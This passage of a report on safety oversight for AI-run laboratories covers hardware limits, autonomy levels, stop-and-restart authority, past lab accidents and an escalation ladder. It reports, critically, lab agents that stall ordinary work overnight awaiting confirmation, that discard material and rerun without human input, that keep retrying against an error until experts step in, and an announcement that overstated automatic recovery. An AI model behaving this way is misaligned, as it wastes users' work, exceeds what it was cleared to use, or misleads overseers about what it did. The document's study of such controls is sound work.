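An earlier system used simpler rules and was tested on real robot arms. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software they built with a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. It had eleven general rules (for example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed) and four specific to that laboratory (for example, a container needs a stopper before it goes into the centrifuge).

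RABIT intercepts each command and checks whether the rules allow it in the current state. If they don't, it halts the experiment and alerts the user. If they do, RABIT predicts the equipment's resulting state, lets the command run and compares the prediction with what the devices report. A mismatch also halts the experiment. If a door reports "closed" after an "open" command, for example, something is probably broken.

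To test RABIT, a collaborator played a careless programmer and introduced 16 bugs into experiment scripts. Most of the hardware was cheap robot arms and cardboard mock-ups. RABIT caught 8 of the bugs at first and 12 after the team modified it. Adding a simulator of the surrounding equipment raised the total to 13. RABIT raised no false alarms.

The improvement from 8 to 12 came from fixing failures the team had already seen, so it doesn't measure how RABIT would do with new bugs. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the detection rate as a forecast. The pattern of misses is more useful, because the modified version caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment but only one of three that would have wasted material. The gripper had no pressure sensor, so RABIT couldn't tell when an arm had failed to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without the vial.

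People also have to enter the rules correctly. One researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team spent another four finding the mistakes, including a minus sign that should have been a plus. A robot that uses a number with the wrong sign will steer around empty space and may hit the actual obstacle.

RABIT halts the experiment when a rule is violated, because the laboratory asked for that. Wattoo and colleagues point out that halting can itself be dangerous, since someone could walk into an arm that has stopped while holding a volatile substance. They suggest moving to a fail-safe condition instead. The stop should therefore suit the step the robot was on, which may mean finishing the movement and putting the vial down.

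### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

The newest attempt to write such limits down is the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI agents to find and operate instruments. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*). According to Anthropic, each device has a driver, software that accepts basic commands such as "read the temperature" and "set the temperature". The driver also produces a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

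QuEra, which tested MHS, says that MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the AI model. An interlock is a device that blocks an action until some condition holds, such as a door being closed. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, adds in *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* that its own safety system remains in control beneath the MHS limits, which can stop the agent earlier. This arrangement is sensible because a mistake in the MHS file leaves the manufacturer's protection in place.

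People supply the file's contents, either by writing them in ordinary language or by letting an AI agent interview them about the equipment. The interview is convenient, but a tired student's guess about a maximum temperature could become an enforced limit. A safety officer should approve the finished file before the first unattended run, as with any other operating limit.

noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an Italian software company's review of the pilot projects, describes what happened when Carnegie Mellon University tested the limits. The team deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond and an emergency stop that somebody had already pressed. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

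This is a good result, but the system only had to refuse to start. If a camera disconnects while the arm is carrying a plate, the problem is harder, because the system has to choose between finishing the movement and stopping with the plate in mid-air. The published accounts don't report such a test.

The same pilot later measured how a dye responded to dilution. The first result fitted the expected curve poorly, so the agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran the experiment again, with no human input. The design allowed this, and an expert would probably have done the same. The decision used up only a plate of dye, but it would have been a serious mistake with a patient's only tissue sample. A device limit wouldn't have prevented it, since every movement was within range, so the PI has to specify separately what the agent may use up or throw away.

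At Genentech, a biotechnology company, an agent optimizing how a robot pipetted a viscous protein solution kept going when it should have stopped. According to noze, when bubbles caused an error, the agent retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Both noze and *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) report that human experts had to intervene. After they explained the cause, the agent moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run.

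Earlier in the run, the agent had recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up pipette tips, so an operator could reasonably let it retry some errors a fixed number of times. If the first retry makes the reading worse, the run should pause. Repeated retries are harmless when they only produce foam in a protein solution, but they would be harmful with a blocked pressure line.

QuEra's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged slightly risky, and some experiments waited all night for an answer. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough.

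As of 29 August, noze could not find a published specification, a written security model or a test suite for checking whether a driver follows the standard. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* notes that Anthropic's announcement doesn't detail role-based permissions or audit logs. Permissions would determine who can change a limit or lift a stop, and logs would show who did. Until these exist, an institution that uses MHS has to supply them itself.

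### What the EU will require

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the new regulation is the first EU machinery law to cover AI-based safety functions and machinery whose behaviour evolves by itself. For high-risk categories, manufacturers will no longer be able to certify their own products. A notified body, an outside organization authorized by a member state, will have to assess them.

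TNW suggests that anyone who writes an MHS file limiting a robot arm's speed may have written a regulated safety component. This is possible, but ordinary software can enforce a fixed maximum speed, and the stricter assessment is meant for safety functions that depend on machine learning. A camera system like Chemist Eye, in which an AI model helps decide where robots go during a fire, seems a likelier candidate if someone sells it as a safety device. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether a model that has finished learning still counts as evolving.

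The regulation also exempts machinery specially built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A university's home-made rig may therefore be exempt, while a commercial robot in the same room is covered. The regulation governs products, so the institution decides who may stop a run and who may restart it.

### Why anyone should be able to stop and few should restart

Someone who stops a run needs only a reason to doubt that it is safe. To restart it safely, a person has to know that the doubt was mistaken or that somebody has dealt with the cause. For example, a cleaner who smells burning knows enough to stop the robots but not to restart them.

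A premature restart can also do more harm than a needless stop, because it can repeat the original fault with nobody watching. A needless stop wastes time and perhaps samples, and everyone finds out about it the next morning. This difference supports the University of Michigan's approach, which lets any member of staff stop a dangerous activity but requires several parties to verify the controls before it resumes.

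A needless stop can still destroy work in progress. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, says that errors in an overnight cell culture run could ruin the experiment and set a laboratory back by months. The company has an interest in saying so, but cells that miss a feeding do die. The PI will want to hide the stop button if a visitor can destroy months of work by pressing it.

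Too many false alarms can also make a laboratory less safe. Wattoo and colleagues visited a second laboratory at their university, where the staff had stopped using safety sensors because of the risk of frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

Everyone should have a way to stop work that does little damage. A button on every wall and every operator's phone could block new jobs and pause the current run at its next safe point. The laboratory could reserve the more destructive options for people who know the equipment, except for an emergency stop that anyone could use on seeing a person in danger. It should also promise not to blame anyone for stopping a run in good faith, because a student who has been shouted at over lost samples will hesitate the next time.

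The restriction on restarts should apply only after a suspension, a breached safety limit or a failed safeguard. After an ordinary fault, such as a jammed rack, the operator who clears the jam can restart the robots. If staff had to wait two days for the safety officer every time a rack jammed, they would soon stop reporting jams.

Software can also restart some runs. Automata has demonstrated a system that detects labware in the wrong slot and gets a diagnosis and a recovery plan from Claude. Automata's platform then checks the plan, with no user involved. Automatic recovery seems reasonable for a misplaced plate, provided it stays within the operating limits. After a breach of a limit, it would allow a restart to depend on the judgment of software that may have caused the problem.

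Claims of fully automatic recovery also need checking. Tetsuwan Scientific, another company in the MHS preview, had a camera system that detected bubbles in a tube. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* says Anthropic's announcement gave the impression that the agent had arranged the rest of the recovery with a networked centrifuge. Tetsuwan's own report says that the system messaged a person, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. Overnight, this recovery would have required someone to come in to the laboratory.

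### Four conditions for a restart

Restarting can be physically easy. On the Agilent robot, a user turns the red button until it pops up, removes anything blocking the light curtain (which detects objects near the robot), and clicks "Retry". Under IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine by itself, so clicking "Retry" is a separate decision. The user can complete all three steps without knowing why somebody pressed the button.

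After a serious stop, a laboratory should first establish the cause. In the earlier example of the reactor that read 86 °C, a new sensor would fix a false reading but not a faulty controller. Before accepting either explanation, the officer should ask what evidence rules out the other.

When nobody finds the cause, the laboratory could resume with a person in the room and a second sensor if the worst outcome is a spoiled sample. If the worst outcome is a fire or an infection, the laboratory should redesign the step or leave it out.

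Next, somebody has to verify the correction with a test that would fail if the fault were still there. Rerunning the experiment and seeing nothing unusual is weak evidence, since the fault may be rare. Checking the result with a different instrument also helps. QuEra's controller treats the laser as recovered only when two separate measurements agree, because a laser can look stable after settling at the wrong frequency.

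Someone other than the person who made the correction or the person who wants the results should sign off the restart. This will usually be the safety officer, with an engineer's advice. If someone has to bypass an interlock to free a stuck machine, the bypass should expire by itself. Under the instructions for a large telescope, LSST's *MTRotator CCW Limit Switches and Pull Cord Alarms*, staff can override one alarm for exactly three minutes before it becomes active again. A similar limit would prevent a laboratory's robots from running all night with a safety switch disabled.

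Finally, work should resume in stages. Safe-SDL defines six levels of autonomy. At level 0, people control everything. At level 1, a person approves each step, and at level 2, the AI works while a person watches continuously. At level 3, it works alone within strict limits, with a person on standby. At level 4, it works for longer periods with occasional oversight. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Safe-SDL describes as out of reach for now.

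Under Safe-SDL's automatic demotion rule, the 86 °C reading might move the laboratory from level 3 to level 2 until somebody finds the cause and verifies the correction. To return to level 3, the team could run the reactor with water, then with one small batch while somebody watches, then with the full set during the day, and finally overnight.

Automatic demotion means that nobody has to argue for stopping work at 2:40 a.m. But level 2 requires a person to watch, and the room is empty at that hour. In practice, demoting an unattended laboratory to level 2 means stopping it, so the software must be able to reach a safe state first. The rule also gives staff a reason to set loose limits, since these are less likely to trigger a demotion. This is another reason the PI should not control the safety limits alone.

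Safe-SDL is a proposal. Its demotion rule is plausible, but no controlled trial has compared laboratories that use it with laboratories that don't, and there is no evidence yet of how many accidents it would prevent. Safe-SDL calls its current text version 1.0 and says that future versions will include results from deployment.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Before a laboratory moves from level 2 to level 3, Safe-SDL calls for enough incident-free operation to support the safety claim statistically, "typically hundreds of successful operations". Three hundred clean runs could support that claim without proving the system safe.

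Let *p* be the chance of an incident in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So after 300 clean runs, we can say with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about 1% per run. After *n* clean runs, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

An incident rate of 1% would be fine for jammed racks, but the incidents accumulate over many runs. The GPT-5 project tested about 36,000 mixtures. In 36,000 runs, a 1% rate would mean 360 incidents, and 300 runs without an incident would not have ruled out that rate. To bring the upper bound down to one incident in 10,000 runs, the laboratory would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would take 82 years at one run a night.

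The successful operations must also be independent. A Ginkgo plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, or 312 wells. If each well counted as a successful operation, a single plate would satisfy the criterion, even though one wrong number in the protocol could have affected every well. A laboratory should count separate runs, and restart the count from zero when it changes the software, the equipment or the hazard. If each run lasted as long as AutoDNA's 203.5-hour demonstration, 300 consecutive runs would take about seven years.

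Clean runs are also a poor test of a repair. If a fault occurs on average once in 200 runs and the repair does nothing, the laboratory still has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without the fault.

Deliberately causing the fault is much faster. The team could send the reactor's controller a false reading of 86 °C, see whether it closes the feed valve, and repeat this 300 times under varied conditions in a day or two. If the controller responds correctly every time, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If real overheating occurs in one run in 100 and the controller fails less than 1% of the time, uncontrolled overheating should occur in fewer than one run in 10,000, or at most about four times in 36,000 runs instead of 360.

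Carnegie Mellon's six induced faults are a start. But even if they had been a random sample, catching all six would be compatible with missing up to 39% of possible faults. The tests also have to resemble the real fault. A false temperature reading tests the controller and the valve but not the coolant pump, so the team should also switch the pump off, with water in the reactor, and check that the alarm sounds.

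## What do past laboratory accidents and suspensions show?

Conventional laboratories have had many accidents, and investigators have examined a few of them closely. Two explosions at American universities followed warnings that could have led somebody to stop the work. Two government laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had to suspend research on dangerous pathogens. People planned the work and did it by hand in all four places, so these cases are only analogies for an AI-operated laboratory. They are evidence of how institutions respond to warnings, but not of how often robots fail.

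### Texas Tech, 2010

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive powder in a mortar when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, he was working on a Department of Homeland Security-funded project to detect explosives. He had joined the project about a year earlier with no experience of explosives, and prepared by reading the literature.

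The two PIs had set a limit of 100 milligrams on the amount anyone could make. They told some of the students and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

The student and a first-year colleague then made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They wanted enough for several tests and worried that separate batches might differ. One test drops a hammer on up to 20 milligrams of the compound at a time, so twenty drops would need up to 400 milligrams. The limit would therefore have hindered their testing even if they had known about it, though 10 grams was far more than the tests required. They didn't consult the PIs, and no written laboratory, department or university rule required them to.

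They also assumed that a larger amount would behave like the smaller amounts, which did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane. The student wetted about half the powder with hexane, broke up the clumps, took off his goggles and walked away. He then came back without the goggles to stir it once more.

About three years earlier, the same research groups had two warnings. In one, a student's reaction gave off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, which made the banging worse, and the student who had started it fled. People told the board the lesson was that she should have stayed to inform the emergency responders. That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't address why she had started the reaction without a formal hazard evaluation.

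In the other, a student used the wrong units and made 30 grams of an explosive. The PI found out when the student mentioned the amount at a group meeting, and immediately divided the material into smaller, safer quantities. The student who was injured in the 2010 explosion saw this happen. Nobody reported it outside the research groups.

The PI dealt well with the immediate danger, but the university learned nothing from the incident. Had there been a written report, someone might have asked how students were supposed to know the limit. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when converting nanolitres to microlitres, but the Ginkgo plate contained sugar rather than a hazardous material.

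### Who could have stopped the Texas Tech work

The principal investigators could have stopped the 10-gram batch if they had known about it. The university's safety office regarded itself as a consultant and could not have ordered them to stop it, because it "had no authority to shut down a laboratory".

The university's inspector and the chemistry department's safety adviser frequently found violations in the department's 118 laboratories. They told the principal investigators (PIs) and the department chair, but often nobody corrected the problems. Some PIs thought that telling the chair amounted to "building a case" against them. The board also points out that a chair responsible for safety has a potential conflict of interest, because the chair usually runs a research laboratory too.

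The safety office belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance. The provost and the vice president for research had more influence over faculty, but nobody expected the office to send them its findings.

Being able to close laboratories would probably have helped the safety office deal with the repeated violations. It would not by itself have stopped the 10-gram batch, because the students hadn't even told their PIs about it. The office would also have needed a rule requiring students to ask before scaling up, and someone to pass the request on.

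An AI-operated laboratory can enforce this kind of rule more easily, because software could reject any design above 100 milligrams or hold it until a person approves it.

After the explosion, all the universities in the programme voluntarily stopped their work with explosive materials until they had made safety changes and an independent board of explosives experts could audit their written procedures. This took about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. The precedent is useful for laboratories that share software or equipment, because an accident in one can be a reason to stop similar work in the others.

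The expert board recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams because, under Navy guidelines, that amount could injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's principal investigators chose 50 milligrams instead, and this time a university committee recorded the limit. The university also moved its safety office under the vice president for research. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended a system for reporting incidents and near misses, with one authority responsible for making sure someone acts on the reports. The agency's *Status Change Summary* lists this recommendation as closed after acceptable action.

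### Hawaii, 2016

On 16 March 2016, a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. Her laboratory fed the gases to bacteria that make a raw material for bioplastics. The university commissioned an outside investigation, and the resulting UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) gives an unusually full account of the warnings:

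- In October 2015, soon after she arrived, the researcher asked in her meeting notes whether they needed to keep oxygen below the explosion limit. She also asked whether a richer mixture that was safe on a small scale would be safe on a larger one. The investigators found no answers to her questions.
- In December, a 13-gallon steel tank arrived. Its instructions said that it was for dry air only and that nobody should use it for flammable gases. The technician who repaired its leaks assumed that it would hold air.
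- In January 2016, a safety inspector visited the laboratory. The tank was already there, but nobody questioned its use.
- Weeks before the accident, the researcher told her PI that she had received electric shocks from the tank and from a smaller pressure vessel.
- On 15 March, she pressed the button on the smaller vessel's pressure gauge and heard a crack. The gases had reacted, and the dishes inside were singed and broken. She told the PI, who advised her not to use that vessel again.
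- On 16 March, she pressed the button on the tank's gauge, which was the same model, and the tank exploded.

The investigators concluded that static electricity had probably ignited the gas. Under ideal conditions, hydrogen can ignite with as little as 0.02 millijoules. A static shock that a person can feel has considerably more energy than that, so the shocks were a serious warning.

The larger tank was also far more dangerous, because it held roughly 30 to 40 times as much gas as the vessel normally did. The tank held 50 litres at about nine times atmospheric pressure, while the vessel normally held 3.8 litres at three or four times atmospheric pressure.

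The PI had asked the researcher about her safety duties before hiring her, which the investigators praised as good and uncommon practice. He had also recommended gloves to prevent static discharges. On 15 March, however, he took only the damaged vessel out of use. That would have been enough only if the fault had been confined to the vessel, but the tank had the same gas mixture and the same gauge.

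Even that limited stop may not have lasted. The investigators later found the vessel in its incubator with cultures inside, and its pressure was higher than usual, so somebody had probably refilled it. A label or a lock would have been harder to ignore than the PI's advice.

In the second volume of its report, the UC Center for Laboratory Safety says the near miss should have automatically triggered an immediate shutdown of all operations and a thorough investigation. It recommends that anyone who is involved in a near miss or sees one, including an undergraduate, be able to call a stop. The stop might extend to similar work elsewhere in the facility.

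The report also suggests that nobody did this because people tend to see a hazard as less risky when they have chosen it, feel in control of it and are used to it. The laboratory had used the small vessel for about eight months without trouble, and the tank had survived ten fillings. However, by the calculation in the previous section, ten accident-free runs are compatible with an accident rate of up to 26% per run.

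### What an automatic alarm would have missed

The Hawaii researchers thought the tank was safe because they kept it below its maximum working pressure of 140 pounds per square inch. The last filling reached about 117. Software enforcing the same limit in an AI-operated laboratory would have allowed all eleven fillings.

The near miss might not have triggered an alarm either. The pressure in the small vessel fell as the hydrogen and oxygen reacted and the resulting water condensed. Unless a sensor detected a brief spike at the start, the reading would have moved away from the upper limit. To detect the event, the laboratory would have needed an alarm for any sudden, unexplained change in pressure. It would have been better to prohibit storing an explosive mixture, which the investigators say nobody should do.

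The static shocks would not have appeared in an automatic log. People who load or repair robots will notice similar things, and they need an easy way to add them to the record.

The researcher's questions in October were probably the best warning, because they identified the hazard five months before the explosion. In an AI-operated laboratory, the planning software might generate a similar question before a run. An unanswered safety question, whether from software or a new member of staff, should prevent the run from starting, just as an unanswered request for approval should.

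With automation, a robot could have pressed the button instead of the researcher. But the tank would have been just as explosive, and the blast also damaged adjacent laboratories and hallways. The Hawaii experiments already ran unattended after hours, usually for three to five days and once for twelve. The investigators considered a detonation "bound to occur" because so many things could have ignited the gas. If it had happened at night, the researcher might have been safely away, but the blast could still have injured someone walking past the empty room.

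### Authority was only part of the problem

At Texas Tech, the safety office reported to the wrong vice president and had no power to close a laboratory. At Hawaii, the safety office already reported to the vice chancellor for research, which the investigators called an excellent arrangement, but it still missed the tank that exploded.

The office had 22 staff, but only two directly supported research operations and provided safety training. The campus had more than 500 laboratory rooms, or about 250 for each of the two. Inspectors sometimes visited when no researchers were present and didn't return to check that PIs had corrected the problems. Their checklist had two questions about storing gas cylinders but none about using them safely. The January inspection noted only documentation problems. The investigators said that talking with the laboratory's staff might have revealed what was in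 the tank.

Hawaii's occupational safety agency cited the university for 15 violations, with fines of up to $115,500, according to Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast*. The university set up a faculty-led committee to review experiments with highly hazardous substances or processes.

The committee is a good idea because most safety staff can't recognize every hazard in specialized research. The investigators believed that other researchers at the same institute would have seen the danger if they had reviewed the protocol. An institution with an AI-operated laboratory could have an outside scientist review the most hazardous runs, in addition to the PI and the safety officer. The outside scientist would also help the officer judge a PI's claim that a strange reading is harmless.

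A safety officer who reads near-miss reports once a week would probably have read the Hawaii report after the explosion. Weekly reading is fine for a jammed rack, but somebody should phone the officer the same day about a near miss that could have maimed someone.

Both investigations began with an explosion and worked backwards, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Many laboratories presumably have static shocks or mistakes with units that lead to nothing and that no outside investigator examines. We therefore can't estimate from these two cases how often such warnings are followed by an accident, or how many needless stops a strict policy would cause.

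This is a reasonable objection to stopping all work after a single static shock, but a weak one to stopping after the crack on 15 March, because the gas had ignited and a much larger quantity was in use in the same room. The laboratory would have lost some bacterial cultures if it had gone without the tank for a few days.

### The Army institute at Fort Detrick, 2019

The suspension of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases began with a waste treatment problem. The institute works with select agents and relied on a plant at Fort Detrick to sterilize its wastewater with steam. KFF Health News' *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways* reports that the plant was in disrepair even before flooding in May 2018. Staff tried to keep each basement tank about half full, but the flooding made this impossible.

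Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which oversaw the institute's select agent work, had apparently not recognized how bad the plant's condition was. KFF Health News notes that the director of the CDC's select agent programme had previously spent eight years at the institute, including as its responsible official. An institution that wants an independent review may want to consider where its inspectors used to work, although the director's history doesn't show that he was lenient.

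After the plant failed, the institute treated its wastewater with chemicals instead. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019) reported that the switch required many changes to infrastructure, procedures and working practices. The CDC inspected the institute in June 2019 and found deficiencies. On 18 July, the institute received a cease and desist letter, according to Military Times' *Senator asking questions about Army lab shutdown* (2019), and the government suspended its registration for select agents.

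About fourteen months had passed since the plant failed. A replacement system can be safe, so the delay doesn't mean that the CDC should have suspended everything in May 2018. But changing a safeguard affects all the work that depends on it, so the change needs a review before that work continues. An AI-operated laboratory would need the same review if it replaced a ventilation system or the software that enforces its limits.

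ABC7 obtained CDC documents that describe several violations at the institute besides the wastewater problems, and the CDC labelled some of them serious. Staff had propped open a door while they removed large amounts of biohazardous waste, which made contaminated air more likely to reach people without respirators. One person had repeatedly stepped partly into a room without the required respiratory protection while others worked on an infected animal.

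The CDC recorded that this last violation "resulted in a respiratory occupational exposure to select agent aerosols". In its own account, the U.S. Army (2020) said that employee health, public health and the environment were never at risk, and that nobody had detected infectious agents outside containment areas. An exposure does not always cause infection, but the CDC's finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that employees faced no risk. This is a good reason for someone outside the institution to assess an incident before work restarts.

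Video of people at work revealed some of these failures, and the institute could have learned of them earlier if somebody had been responsible for watching it. AI-operated laboratories can produce huge numbers of recordings, and a safety officer could review a small sample each week, especially from nights when nothing seemed to go wrong.

The suspension covered only the institute's work with select agents. Research on the new coronavirus could proceed because the government had not classified the virus as a select agent. An institution that suspends its own work should decide what to stop by asking which experiments rely on the failed safeguard, rather than by legal category, since an unlisted virus may enter the same drains as a listed one.

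A spokeswoman said operations would resume when both the Army and the CDC were satisfied that the institute could safely and consistently meet all standards, according to Fox News. In November 2019, the CDC partly lifted the suspension, and the institute resumed limited work with select agents. Army leaders and the CDC had to review and approve each set of studies. After another site visit, the CDC fully restored the registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, just over eight months after the suspension began.

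This is an example of the staged restart recommended in the previous section. It was slow, partly because two bodies had to be satisfied, but it meant that neither the scientists nor the institute could decide alone that the problems were over. An AI-operated laboratory with harmless materials wouldn't need such an elaborate process, though it could still begin with a few runs approved by someone outside the research group.

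Communication was poorer. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland complained that he had learned of the shutdown from press reports several weeks later. He had no role in making the laboratory safe, but people who live nearby and their representatives will want to know why a laboratory like this has closed. If they first hear of it from a newspaper, they may assume the institution is hiding something worse.

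### The NIH laboratory at Fort Detrick, 2025

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs another high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, the Integrated Research Facility. It can work at biosafety level 4, the highest level. All experimental work there stopped at 5 p.m. on 29 April 2025. An official at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, confirmed the pause (Schemmel, 2025, *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*).

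The department called it a "safety stand-down". The Office of Representative Elfreth said that personnel issues involving contract staff had reportedly compromised safety protocols. In *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*, the conservative outlet The Blaze attributed to a department official the more specific claim that a contract researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. Schemmel's source also described repeated safety incidents dating back to the previous administration.

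A later letter from members of Congress dates the incident to 10 March, 50 days before the stop. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said he did not learn of it for weeks. That would explain part of the delay, but not who on site knew about the incident or why nobody told him sooner.

If the allegation is true, the laboratory needed to immediately stop any work that relied on equipment the person could have reached. Some of that work might have resumed once somebody had checked the equipment and barred the person from the building. A pattern of repeated incidents would be a better reason to close the whole facility. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these reasons led the department to stop all work.

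It is even less clear when the suspension ended. The Office of Senator Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks, McClain Delaney Press Trump Administration* says that the suspension appeared to have shut down the laboratory's work for months. In a letter of 18 March 2026, the three lawmakers wrote as though the suspension was over, but asked when the government had lifted it (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). They also asked what an FBI investigation had found, whether any safety procedures had changed, and when the laboratory would be fully operational. By then, the NIH had moved the laboratory to a different division.

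The Army institute's suspension has a start date, a restart condition and a letter that ended it. The NIH case has a start time, but almost a year later two senators and a member of the House couldn't tell when the suspension had ended or what had changed. There may be good internal records. Still, a suspension notice should state what has stopped and what has to happen before it can resume, and the restart should have its own dated document. Otherwise, staff may also be unsure whether they are allowed to work.

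The lawmakers also asked what had happened to the laboratory's 168 personnel and its animals. A suspended laboratory still needs people to feed animals, maintain freezers and guard hazardous material. An AI-operated laboratory may have very few people who can do this work by hand, so its suspension plan should name them and specify which robots may keep running to look after the material.

### Why a clean record would prove little

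The mishaps in AI-operated laboratories described earlier, such as the overfilled Ginkgo plate, were minor, but that is weak evidence that the laboratories are safe. Many of the published demonstrations used fairly harmless materials, so even a bad failure would have hurt nobody.

Incident reporting is also patchy. In its Texas Tech study, the Chemical Safety Board said that it had gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001, but that the US had no national system for tracking incidents and near misses. The 30 grams of explosive at Texas Tech became public only because investigators came after a later explosion. A company that wants to sell autonomous laboratories has even less reason than a university to publicize a near miss.

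A small number of laboratories can also go years without a serious accident by luck. The board's 120 incidents over about ten years average 12 a year. It cited an estimate of more than 110,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in academic laboratories, so there was about one known incident a year for every 9,000 of them. If 500 people worked in AI-operated laboratories and incidents came to light at the same rate, we would expect to hear of one about every 18 years.

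If AI-operated laboratories were three times as dangerous, we would expect one every six years, and we would still have a 61% chance of hearing of none in three years. These figures are crude, because the board's list was incomplete and the 500 is only an illustration. But they show why we can't tell a safe laboratory from a fairly dangerous one after only a few quiet years. Reports of near misses would help us tell sooner, because near misses are more common than injuries.

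### The four cases compared

The table lists the main stop in each case. For Hawaii, it lists the PI's response to the near miss the day before the explosion.

| Case | Warning or trigger | Who stopped the work | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Tech, 2010 | Two earlier incidents went unreported outside the research groups; an explosion then injured a student | The universities in the programme, voluntarily | Work with explosive materials at all of them | About 4 months at Texas Tech; up to 10 months elsewhere | Safety changes and an audit by independent experts |
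| Hawaii, 2016 | Unanswered questions, static shocks and a small explosion the day before | The PI, by advising the researcher | One small vessel; the large tank stayed in use | Somebody probably refilled the vessel later | None; the advice was not to use it again |
| Army institute, 2019 | A failed steam plant, then an inspection that found wider problems | The federal select agent programme | All work with select agents | Just over 8 months, with limited work from November | Army and CDC both satisfied; approval of each set of studies during the partial restart |
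| NIH facility, 2025 | Alleged tampering with protective equipment; reports of repeated incidents | The health department and the NIH | All experimental work | Apparently months; lawmakers were still asking for the end date in March 2026 | Unclear from the public accounts |

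## When should an incident move from a log entry to a suspension?

At Hawaii, the PI had about a day to decide what a small explosion meant for the safety of a much larger tank. An institution can make most of that decision in advance by setting escalation thresholds, conditions that trigger a higher level of response to an incident.

A search of research preprints found no institution's published thresholds for suspending an AI-operated laboratory. Institutions' own safety manuals, which the search didn't cover, may contain some. A few laboratories have published narrower rules, such as when software should pause a run or call a person, but there has been little testing. Liu and colleagues never used their emergency stop during the campaign in which their AI agent ran a measuring instrument in Toronto, and they haven't tested whether a condition set in advance would pause the work and bring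 in a person.

### A four-level ladder

The ladder below draws on those narrower rules, practice in other industries and the accidents described earlier. No regulator or laboratory has adopted it. A "workflow" here means one kind of experiment, with its procedure, equipment and materials.

| Level | Response | Triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The operator logs the event and work continues | A fault with a known cause and no hazard; a forbidden request that the software refused | On-call operator |
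| 2. Notify and review | The PI and safety officer review it by the next working day; work may continue | A near miss that could have caused only minor harm; a first unexplained fault; a failed safeguard with a working backup; an unusual number of minor faults | Safety officer, with the PI |
| 3. Suspend one workflow | No new runs of that workflow; the current run goes to its safe state | A minor injury; a near miss that could have caused serious harm; a breached safety limit; a failed safeguard with no backup; lost monitoring of a hazard; an unapproved action that reached the equipment; the same unexplained fault twice | Safety officer |
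| 4. Suspend all autonomous operation | No new runs of any workflow; all equipment goes to its safe state | A serious injury; hazardous material outside its containment; a level 3 cause that other workflows may share; loss of the logs or of the ability to stop the robots | Safety officer |

If an incident meets several triggers, the highest level applies. At levels 3 and 4, the operator or the software pauses the work immediately, and the pause lasts until the safety officer lifts it or confirms the suspension.

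### Harm, near misses and containment

An injury should stop at least the workflow that caused it, because the next run could injure someone else in the same way. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a similar rule for service robots in places such as care homes. Under this rule, operators log a procedural deviation that injures nobody. A minor injury or a near miss automatically suspends the robot's permission to do that task, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. The proposal has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from Wybe Labs, the company that wrote the certification scheme the rule relies on.

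It would be better to grade each near miss by the worst outcome it could plausibly have had than to suspend work after every one. If a robot arm swings through the spot where a technician was standing a minute earlier, it could have fractured the technician's skull, so the workflow should stop. A robot that almost drops a tube of salt water needs only a review. Suspending work after every near miss would be too strict for most laboratories, because a laboratory that had two a week would suspend work about 100 times a year.

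The word "plausibly" matters because one can imagine almost any fault leading to a fire. The PI and the safety officer can avoid some arguments by writing down the worst credible outcome for each workflow before its first run.

It is too early to leave this grading to software. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests how well AI models analyse robot failures in chemistry laboratories, including how well they judge a failure's severity. Earlier tests mostly covered detecting a failure or assigning it to a broad category.

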